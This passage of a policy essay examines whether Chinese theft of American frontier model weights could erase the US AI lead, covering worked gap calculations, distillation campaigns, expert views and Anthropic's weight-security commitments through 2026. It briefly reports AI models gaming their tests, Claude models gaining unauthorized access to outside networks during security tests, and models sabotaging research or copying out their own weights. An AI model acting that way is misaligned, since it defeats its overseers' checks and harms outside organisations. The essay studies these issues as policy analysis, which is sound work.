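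Regular thefts would also require the company's security to keep failing in the same way. In *AI 2027*, Chinese planners expect that they may get only one chance to steal the weights, because the company will notice and tighten its security. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to that scenario, Dean (2025) assumes that the US government would learn of a theft within a month. He thinks the company would then need about 12 months to raise its protection from SL3 to SL5 on RAND's scale, even with the government's top-priority help. On the illustrative schedule, China could try again halfway through those 12 months.

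### Theft when AI does the research

The worked example assumes that both speeds stay constant. Amodei does not expect that, because he thinks AI that helps build better AI could make a temporary lead last. If he is right, stealing the weights would speed up the thief's progress as well as close the gap.

Using the same illustrative numbers, suppose the American company's AI triples its research speed, so the company makes three months of progress each month, measured at the old speed. Without a theft, China still makes 0.7 months of progress, and the gap widens by 2.3 months each month. With a theft, China's research speed triples too, but its chip shortage still holds it to 70% of the American speed, or 2.1 months of progress, so the gap widens by only 0.9 months each month.

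| Start of the period | Gap after one year without theft | Gap after one year with theft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research, 7-month lead | 10.6 months | 3.6 months |
| AI triples research speed, 7-month lead | 34.6 months | 10.8 months |

The theft erases seven months of the owner's lead in the ordinary case and about 24 months in the tripled case, so a theft matters more when AI does the research. But the owner also pulls ahead faster afterward, recovering a seven-month lead in about eight months instead of 23. A theft at that point would be the most damaging one possible, but it would not by itself put the thief ahead.

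That result depends on the assumption that compute limits the thief to 70%. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) helps show why it might. The paper describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, and gives the example of 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human. A country with a tenth of the chips might run 1,000 copies, which would still do the work of 100,000 human researchers. With so much labor available, each side would probably be short of something else, most obviously compute for experiments.

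In *AI 2027*, too, research labor stops being the main constraint. The fictional American company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times faster than normal. This makes its algorithmic progress only four times faster, because of other bottlenecks and because each additional programmer adds less than the one before. Later, the company's main shortage is compute for experiments.

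The scenario also shows why a thief might wait. In early 2026, Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%, and stealing it could speed up China's research by nearly as much. By January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of that progress. Chinese leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 while they can and waiting for a better model that may be too well guarded to steal. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

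Before the theft, DeepCent, the fictional Chinese national project, was about six months behind OpenBrain. By August 2027 it has adapted the stolen model to its own needs and is two months behind. It is working at only half of OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit", and its AI multiplies research speed by 10, compared with 25 in the United States. The scenario projects that the gap will grow. Part of China's success comes from a spy who passes on the design of the next model, so the weights alone would have left it further behind.

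DeepCent's two-month lag is a larger gap in capability than a six-month lag would be at Agent-2's pace, because research is now moving much faster. AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by between 10 and 25, so two months contain roughly 20 to 50 months of progress at the old human pace. Six months at Agent-2's tripled pace would contain 18. DeepCent still does far better than it would have done without Agent-2, and American officials see no room to slow down because they think they would lose catastrophically if they stopped.

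AI 2027 is a story built from estimates, and its half-speed figure follows from its assumptions about compute. Its writers said 2027 was their single most likely year for such events, but their median forecasts were later. Their 2025 guess that China would be about six months behind in mid-2026 has held up well, but their guess that theft would leave China at half speed has not been tested.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also helped write the scenario, so the two are not independent sources on how much compute matters.

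Compute might also matter less than all of these sources assume. A stolen model that was good at research might find ways to get more out of each chip, and a thief short of chips would have a strong incentive to use it for that. Anthropic's answer is that better algorithms multiply the value of compute rather than replace it, so the owner, with the same model and more chips, would gain more from any such discovery. This is persuasive if both sides make the same discoveries, but less so if either side could do decisive harm once its models passed some level of capability, because a thief who reached that level a few months after the owner could still do that harm.

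Amodei can therefore answer the objection with the export controls he already argues for. If China is short of chips, a theft won't let it overtake. But he also wants a lead to allow time for caution, and the controls protect that time less well. In the illustrative case, the theft immediately erases the company's lead, and a year later the lead is 10.8 months instead of 34.6.

### Whether the lead can be protected at all

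Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that a rival superpower could probably steal the best American weights, and they advise against trying to make this impossible. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. Under the heading "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible", they recommend defenses that would stop well-funded terrorists and employees who want to leak weights for ideological reasons.

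They argue that closing every route a leading state could use might take years of extreme effort. They also argue that the companies would lose many of their best people, since more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Forcing them out would send that talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated.

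Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about the public release of weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists are more likely than states to use such weapons. They think superpowers should stop trying to be the only one with capable AI and compete over chip manufacturing and drones instead. They also think the US couldn't keep a lasting lead, because a state close to a monopoly on advanced AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage its projects. Weight theft is one of the milder steps in the escalation they describe.

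This is compatible with the second step of the objection, since they do not claim that stolen weights would be worthless. They do suggest that a company could make its weights less useful to a thief by announcing that it had hidden backdoors in them, meaning secret weaknesses that it could trigger later. Even if the announcement were a bluff, a military that stole the model would have to worry about relying on it.

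*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a less convincing case against strong security than it does for chips. It calls the measures needed to stop a superpower "ineffective", but RAND described measures that would make theft much harder. A company could also do much more against ordinary state hacking without dismissing its foreign staff. The paper says little about these intermediate measures.

### What China already gets through distillation

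Distillation transfers some of the lead without any theft. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling its models in February 2026. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that foreign companies were using distillation campaigns to release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). OpenAI had also accused Chinese companies of distilling its models earlier in the year. *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft* summarizes an Ars Technica report that China's foreign ministry called the American account "slander".

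The advisory the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September gives the most detail. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around restrictions on customers in China, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

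Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes what the agencies think each company wanted from American models. DeepSeek used them to help train V3 and R1, especially in reasoning, writing and specialized work such as law. Moonshot AI used them from mid-2025 to make its Kimi models better at software engineering and mathematics. By mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its own models to reason step by step.

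The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by distilling American models. If the agencies are right, some of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency came from American research it didn't pay for, which matters when estimating the size of the lead.

The number of months Chinese companies gain from distillation is harder to estimate. The agencies conclude that distillation makes development much faster and cheaper for these companies. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) summarizes their view that it has also helped narrow the performance gap. Anthropic offers a basis for a rough estimate. It hopes for a U.S. lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which depends on Washington stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. The current lead is about six months,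 which implies that it would be something like six to 18 months longer without the two practices. Part of that difference comes from the compute gap, which Anthropic also expects to widen, and the company has an interest in making the estimate high. Even so, the effect of the two practices appears to be in the same range as the seven months lost to a single theft in the worked example.

Some observers doubt that Washington can stop distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, calls it a cheap way to improve weaker models and doubts that the government's plan will frighten Chinese companies. On the CFR podcast, host Sebastian Mallaby objected that everybody distills everybody else's models. Schneider thought the government still had strong tools, including sanctions, lawsuits and a ban on doing business with the companies involved.

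### What weights would add

If Chinese companies can already copy much of what an American model does by asking it questions, stolen weights might seem to add little. The two differ in several ways:

| | Distillation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival gets | An imitation of the skills it asked about | The model itself |
| Which models | Those the rival can reach as a customer | Any model whose files the thief can copy, released or not |
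| Whose chips produce the answers | American companies' | The thief's |
| What the company can do about it | Close accounts, change its answers | Very little once the copy has left |

The most important difference between theft and distillation is probably that theft can give access to unreleased models. Estimates of the American lead mostly compare models that outsiders can test, but companies finish some models long before releasing them and never release others widely. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research, so nobody in China could have distilled it. Stealing an unreleased model like that would erase more than the five or six months in the estimates.

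A thief running its own copy of a model would also avoid the company's defenses against distillation. According to Help Net Security, the agencies advise companies to answer users they suspect of distillation less consistently, limit how much of a model's reasoning they show them, or pass their requests to a weaker model without telling them. The thief could also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse to help with hacking or weapons. Anthropic raises this risk about models whose developers publish their weights.

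In one respect, though, a rival short of chips may do better as a customer than as a thief. When a Chinese researcher uses Claude through a transfer station, the model runs on American hardware, whereas a thief would have to run the stolen model on chips it could otherwise use for experiments. But Anthropic can cut off a customer, and it will be most willing to do so when a model becomes good enough at AI research to matter.

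## Whether a state could steal the weights, and whether any has

Most experts who have published a view think China could steal a leading American model if it tried hard enough, but nobody has publicly shown that it has. The objection depends only on whether China could, since a company can guard its weights badly for years before anyone steals them. Still, a long period without thefts might mean that stealing a model is harder, or matters less to Beijing, than the experts think.

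### What a well-funded state can do

The most detailed assessment is still RAND's 2024 study, which estimates more than 100 SL4-type operations a year for each top state. It relied heavily on expert interviews and did not test any company's defenses.

Model weights are hard to protect because AI companies sell access to their models. A company has to keep copies of the weights on servers that answer customers over the internet, and some of its engineers have to work on those servers. A state can get in through the network, through an employee or by physically entering the data center.

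More evidence comes from Chinese hacking of other targets. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from the first half of 2025, lists break-ins at Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone companies. The telephone breach was so severe that US officials advised people to switch to encrypted messaging. The piece also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 150% more Chinese hacking activity in 2024 than in the year before. It adds that some experts think today's commercial security products cannot protect any internet-connected system against a state.

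This is good evidence that Chinese hackers can get into large American networks, but weaker evidence that they could steal weights. A telephone network has to connect to almost everything, while an AI company can keep its weight files in relatively few places and watch for terabytes of data leaving. Military secrets are a closer comparison. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk published on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the F-35 fighter as its first example of what motivated states try to steal even when the owner badly wants to protect it. The government vets the people who work on such aircraft and classifies the designs, and AI companies can do neither on their own.

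Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, was blunter in April 2026. He told a House hearing that the country was "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the CCP decided to steal them. The hearing summary by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, records no evidence for the claim.

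In November Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, made a similar claim to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He said security at the leading companies is not strong enough. If one of them built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, he thinks there would be "a good chance" that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The transcript links his remark about weak security to a summary of RAND's 2024 study, so his view is not fully independent of it.

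AI has changed since RAND made its estimates. The Cipher Brief mentions a test in which a model took more than 246 actions to break into a simulation of the Equifax network that hackers breached in 2017. Alexandra Alper of Reuters reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her story, that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their own AI agents broke into outside organizations. RAND described a leading state's standard operation as the work of 100 people for a year. If agents can do much of that work, a state can run more such operations, and some weaker states can run their first. The companies can also use agents for defense, and they usually have the best models first. It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders gain more.

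### What Amodei and Altman have said about theft

Amodei has talked about theft by states more freely in interviews than in most of his essays. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Patel pointed out that Coinbase still had its bitcoin and asked whether ordinary tech-company security could be good enough for AGI. Amodei answered that thieves might have taken things and secretly used them. He mentioned a recent case in which hackers had read senior US officials' email through Microsoft. He thought the evidence fitted the view that "when something is really high enough value, then someone acts and it's stolen". He expected people to value AGI so highly that taking it would be like stealing nuclear missiles.

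Schneider raised the subject with Amodei on ChinaTalk in February 2025, shortly after the essay on DeepSeek that left out theft. He paraphrased Amodei as saying in 2023 that a state would succeed in stealing the weights if it made this its top priority, and Amodei did not dispute the paraphrase. Amodei said that keeping the most powerful models from state thieves for two years was "quite challenging" but possible. He said it would take help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves, which he expected to become good at cybersecurity.

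He chose two years because he thought the United States could not get further ahead of China than that. A company only has to protect each model until China could build its equal, but it has to do this for every new model, and the newest one is always the most valuable.

Anthropic was then at ASL-2 on its scale of safety levels. Amodei called this strong but fairly ordinary security for a tech company. He said ASL-3 would protect against capable thieves not working for a state, and only ASL-4 and ASL-5 would protect against states. Anthropic was therefore two levels below the protection it thought necessary against a state when he wrote that January that democracies must have better models than China.

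"Machines of Loving Grace" leaves unclear whether securing the supply chain includes security at AI companies, but Amodei told Schneider in the interview that he had meant it to.

Schneider doubted that the government would be much help, since it had failed to protect the commerce secretary's email or the country's phone calls. He then asked how much a thief could do with stolen weights, and Amodei answered only that question. He said running a stolen model would not be very hard, but using it to develop the next one would be much harder, because its makers had optimized it for a different set of machines.

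Amodei went furthest, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, but he was talking about algorithmic secrets. He described "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and said he was sure that people were trying to steal them and "may be succeeding". He asked for more government help in defending the companies. His remark fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that key methods would leak by mid-2026, but neither man named a case. The remark does not show that Amodei thought anyone had taken weights, which are far larger and harder to move than a few lines of code.

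Altman has been less specific. His 2024 op-ed asked for defenses against hackers who steal weights, so he evidently thought theft was possible, but he did not say how likely it was or who might attempt it.

### Whether DeepSeek stole a model

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made people wonder whether it had stolen model weights from American companies. In *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (April 2025), analysts at the University of Virginia wrote that they had no way to determine this, but thought it unlikely because they saw no indirect signs of a theft. They added that when someone steals weights, probably only the victim will notice.

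Those two statements are in tension, because if only the victim is likely to notice a theft, it means little that outsiders have seen no sign of one. The analysts do not say which signs they looked for. To judge whether DeepSeek had used banned chips, they suggest looking at power consumption, materials and staffing, but a company that had stolen a model might not differ from its rivals in any of these.

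A better reason to doubt the theft is that DeepSeek's results can be explained without it. The analysts calculated that DeepSeek's training methods could produce the efficiency it reported with the 2,048 chips it said it had used. They thought it had probably also distilled an American model, which would have spared it some expensive human annotation. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek fit a familiar trend, in which the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year.

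DeepSeek also published the weights of its models, so an American company could compare them with its own and easily recognize a straight copy. But the comparison would not reveal whether a thief had run the stolen model privately and trained a new model on its answers, because the result would look like ordinary distillation.

### How much silence proves

No state is publicly known to have taken the weights of a leading American model. Alper wrote in autumn 2026 that only a few thefts of weights had come to light. The best-known loss of a model's weights was a leak in 2023, when somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online within about a week of Meta sharing it with approved researchers.

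There may be no publicly known theft because no state has succeeded, because a victim did not notice, or because a victim noticed and kept quiet. The more likely it is that a theft would have become public by now, the more reassuring the silence is. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a leading model at 30%, and the chance that such a theft would have become public at 50%. There is then a 15% chance of a theft that stayed secret and a 70% chance of no theft. Given the silence, the chance that a theft took place is 15 out of 85, or about 18%. In general, a starting estimate of p falls to p(1 − q) / (1 − pq), where q is the chance that a theft would have become public.

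| Chance that a theft would be public by now | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 55% |
| 50% | 18% | 43% |
| 80% | 8% | 23% |

The numbers are only illustrations, but they show that if most thefts would stay secret, the lack of a reported theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A careful spy has every reason to hide a theft, and no files go missing because the spy only copies them. But a company that monitors its network might well notice terabytes leaving.

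Companies may also have reasons to keep quiet about thefts. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that a good norm would be for people to blame companies that leak their models, and for safety researchers to think twice about working there. Such a norm would reward good security but also punish companies that admit a theft. Governments keep secrets too. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Its five headline findings concern the spread of published Chinese models, distillation and the risks of using those models. None mentions stolen weights, but the report has a classified annex.

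The behavior of Chinese companies is more informative than the silence. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillers who switch automatically to another route when an American company blocks one, and who check the answers they receive for signs of countermeasures. A company that already had the weights would have much less reason to do this. At the hearing where Mahmood testified, Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, said that leading AI researchers consistently gave him two reasons for China's rapid progress, neither of which was weight theft: distillation and access to American compute.

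This makes it unlikely that the main Chinese AI companies have had stolen copies of the models they were distilling. It is weaker evidence about the Chinese government. An intelligence service could keep a stolen model for hacking or weapons research and not tell DeepSeek or Alibaba, since a commercial product built on it might expose the theft. It might also want an unreleased model, which no company could distill, so the companies' distillation of released models would not show whether an unreleased one had been stolen.

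### Who has to report a theft

In April 2026 senators sent identical letters to the heads of nine AI companies, including Altman and Amodei, with nine questions to answer by May 20. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they asked how the companies vet and monitor staff with privileged access, and how many Chinese nationals could reach the weights. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) adds that the senators asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies for notifying the government of security threats. Federal law probably doesn't require companies to report every theft, since the senators would then have had little need to ask about such policies.

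Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, went further in letters on September 30 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their weights, and for details of their defenses. According to Alper, he warned that a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead with a single click. He also wrote that a country's security and economic prospects had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. None of the five immediately answered Alper's request for comment, and no replies to either set of letters had surfaced by late November.

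Khanna asked about attempts as well as successes, and the number of attempts would help interpret a lack of reported thefts. If the companies reported many serious attempts and no successful ones, that would be evidence that their defenses work. If they reported almost no attempts, either China isn't trying very hard or the companies are failing to detect its attempts.

Existing reporting rules would not settle whether a state has stolen model weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state government, normally within 15 days. But the law counts stolen weights as an incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, and espionage might never visibly cause either.

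The European Union's rules are stricter. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, though not to the public. The accompanying code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, counts the theft of weights as a serious incident and sets a five-day deadline for a first report.

American securities rules do require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the attorney general allows a delay on national security or public safety grounds. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were listed when Khanna wrote, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not. If a foreign intelligence service had secretly copied one of their models that autumn, the company would have had to tell regulators in Brussels if it noticed, but not the American public.

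## How Anthropic has protected its weights

Anthropic says it protects its weights much better than it did in 2023, but it now promises less about keeping them from states. When Amodei wrote in late 2024 and January 2025 that democracies must stay ahead of China, the company's security standard was meant to stop opportunistic thieves. In May 2025 it adopted a stronger standard, which does not cover attacks by governments that deliberately target the company. Since February 2026 it has recommended that the whole industry protect the most dangerous models against states, but it has not committed to doing so alone.

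### What the company promised in 2023 and 2024

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's published plan for matching its safeguards to what its models can do. The first version took effect in September 2023 and set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) placed its models at the time at ASL-2 and promised to defend their weights against opportunistic attackers. It also promised to give only staff who needed the weights for their jobs access to them, and to run a program to detect insider threats.

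Anthropic promised stronger security for ASL-3, the level for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. It said that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not steal them "without significant expense". The company worked out the measures with RAND's study team before RAND published the study. Anthropic promised to have the measures in place before it trained such a model, to pause training if it did not, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

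The 2023 policy also allowed for an emergency involving a "rogue state", without naming China. If such a state were developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments.

Version 2.0 took effect on October 15, 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company wanted to specify the result its security should achieve rather than the measures to use. It also clarified which attackers ASL-3 covered, excluding state programs that specifically targeted the company. The new version dropped the promise that states would face significant expense. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical comparison of the two versions, adds that the old policy was also meant to deal with a model copying its own weights out, while the new one covered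 only security.

Anthropic dropped protection against distillation from its ASL-2 security standard at the same time, reasoning that models at that level could not yet do enough harm for this to matter. The NSA, CISA and FBI later dated the Chinese distillation campaigns from at least late 2024, so Anthropic removed the commitment at about the time they began. The decision made sense if the only danger was catastrophic misuse, but not if Anthropic also wanted the policy to protect an American lead.

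Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3, and said that many were already in place. It wanted to replace permanent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary grants, each requiring a colleague's approval. It also planned decoys, including fake model weights, and regular searches of its offices for surveillance devices.

"Machines of Loving Grace" appeared in the same month as version 2.0, and under either version Anthropic's models were at ASL-2. They were still at ASL-2 in January 2025, when Amodei published the op-ed with Pottinger and the essay on DeepSeek, and in March, when the company wrote to the White House. Anthropic defined ASL-2 security as a system that could probably stop "most opportunistic attackers". Amodei was open about this limit when Schneider asked him in February 2025, but did not mention it in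 the essays.

### The ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution. The company had not established that the model needed the higher level, but it could no longer rule out that Claude could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

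Anthropic designed the standard mainly to keep an unguarded model away from people who could not otherwise build such weapons. It expected tests to confirm that the model would not make a capable state much more dangerous, so it left states that target the company out of scope. It did not consider how much a stolen model would help a rival country catch up in AI.

| Attacker | Does ASL-3 cover it? |
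|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies | Yes |
| State hackers using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Employees who have that access or can request it | No |
| Insiders working for a state | No |
| State hackers who specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No |

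Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls for ASL-3. One of them, which the company considered unusual and experimental, limits how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold the weights. If an intruder starts copying the weights out, the slow transfer gives the company time to notice the unusual traffic and block it.

The longer the company takes to notice a theft, the lower its bandwidth limit must be. If the weights take up two terabytes and detection takes a day, the limit has to stay below about 23 megabytes per second to keep the thief from finishing first. If detection takes a week, the limit has to stay below about 3.3 megabytes per second. In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, so they were not yet a reliable barrier when the standard took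 effect. The company added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

The other main controls make it harder to reach the weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Staff computers run only approved software, which blocks much ordinary malware. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature that shows who made them. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes so that the extra checks don't slow its engineers much.

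The standard called for roughly 5% to 10% of employees to work on security and related jobs, and Anthropic reported 5.2%, just inside that range. The company conceded that its first implementation would almost certainly be imperfect, and one of its next tasks was to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

### The exclusion of insiders

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on May 14, 2025, about a week before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The changelog confirms reports that the company narrowed the standard just before having to meet it. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic called this a minor revision.

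The change is larger than the term "sophisticated insider" suggests, because the term includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard covers employees who would first have to break into those systems, but not those who already have access or can request it. The two-party rule still makes theft harder for the second group, but Anthropic no longer claims to be highly protected against them.

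The company gave two reasons. First, a weapons catastrophe of the kind ASL-3 addresses would require many people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely if someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards than if someone steals the weights. Second, it thought the dangers from a model able to do entry-level AI research came mainly from the model sabotaging the company's work and did not generally depend on theft.

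Critics answered that someone might steal the weights for another reason, such as their commercial value, and that the model could then spread widely. They also pointed out that a model that could automate junior research would speed up the research of whoever stole it, including an adversary or a less careful company. Some worried about staff at the cloud companies that host Claude. An Anthropic employee replied that the standard covers partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorized access to the weights. The employee added that the company would still treat a theft by an attacker the standard excludes as a security incident.

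Anthropic's first reason is fairly strong, because one thief usually arms fewer people than a method that anyone can use on the public service. The second is much weaker. Amodei had argued four months earlier that a temporary lead might last because AI can help build better AI. If he is right, a rival would most want to steal a model that can do research.

### What version 3 asks of the industry

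Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. In the rewrite, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It therefore separated the plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the industry. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, presents the two side by side.

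| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
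| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Research on stopping the best-resourced attackers; close monitoring of internal AI work | Security roughly at SL4, even against top states; controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

SL4 appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic says these guide its planning and lobbying, but that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It also recommends that developers judge how much security they need by the strongest attackers outside any credible international safety regime. If China joined such a regime, developers there and in the United States would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

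Even the recommendation may be too weak for the last row. SL4 is not meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, and stealing a model that could automate AI research would obviously be a top priority.

When Anthropic explained the rewrite, it cited RAND's 2024 judgment that robust protection against states was out of reach. But that judgment was about SL5, one level above the SL4 that Anthropic recommends. It is a good reason not to promise complete safety from China, and a weaker reason to make SL4 conditional.

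Anthropic also stopped defining future safety levels in advance because it found lists of required controls too rigid. Amodei had told Schneider in February 2025 that ASL-4 and ASL-5 would protect against states. After February 2026, the company used ASLs only to describe the protections it already had.

Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on competitors. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's theft of the model would presumably end it. If competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in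 other situations too.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals on which it publicly grades itself. The company stresses that the goals are not hard commitments. It leaves some details out of the public version to avoid helping attackers, which also makes the goals harder for outsiders to check.

The roadmap includes work on isolated networks. In April 2026 Anthropic began two long-shot research projects, one of them a prototype of its research environment under extreme security. In May it postponed the first deadline from May 15 to September 30 to free people for more immediate improvements. It also said early discussions had made it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". The task force that drafted the SL5 standard, with contributions from Anthropic's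 security staff, wants weights kept on such networks by 2028 or 2029.

By October 19 Anthropic was more positive. It had built the prototype and tested how much isolation would slow its work, though it had not focused on physical security to match. It planned to run some of its models for users in isolated environments "in the near future", and had begun to put other controls from the project into its working systems. The second project had produced a way to check that an answer came from a particular set of weights. This could make it harder to smuggle data out disguised as ordinary answers, though Anthropic describes the purpose more generally as protecting the integrity of its models' outputs.

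Anthropic may meet its broadest security goal too late. It thinks AI might be able to automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But the target date for its broadest security goal, which is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, is July 1, 2027. In October, Anthropic added physical security to that goal because it is building more of its own data centers. It promises to maintain the rigor of its protections but says it cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

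### The company-wide effort of April 2026

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the company has devoted to security since ASL-3. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. The new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and Anthropic's staff were using far more autonomous AI agents than its older monitoring could handle.

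Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. This is good evidence that the company was willing to give up new products for security while competing with OpenAI and Google.

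The results also show how much work remained 11 months after ASL-3 took effect. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which at least some of them had not done before. It reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, although its October 2024 list had already included removing permanent high-level access to weights. It also retired old infrastructure and required internal services to verify each other's identity.

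Anthropic was already training Mythos Preview in February, when it undid three days of training because the model had learned to game its tests. It did not begin working to protect itself against attackers drawn by such a model until about two months later. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to put the security a model required in place before training it. It formally kept to its newer policy, which required only ASL-3 protections, but the security team's reasoning shows that the team thought ASL-3 was no longer enough.

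Two of the texts on China came out during this work. *2028*, which does not mention weight theft, appeared on May 14, in the middle of it. Amodei asked for mandatory weight-security standards in June, when most of his teams had finished the work or were finishing it.

### Leaks and other incidents in 2026

None of the known incidents at Anthropic in 2026 involved the theft of weights. In March, documents describing the unreleased Mythos model leaked. In them, Anthropic described Mythos as its most capable model yet and warned of its cyber risks, according to *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026). The leak revealed to rivals that the model existed and roughly what it could do, but did not give them the model. It still suggests that Anthropic was failing to keep some secrets about Mythos shortly before it began the April effort.

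On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests with their usual safeguards turned off, and an outside testing company had left an internet connection open by mistake. Nobody broke into Anthropic, and Anthropic maintains that its internal security did not contribute. But it called the incidents a failure of operational security because it had relied on one layer of defense where it needed several.

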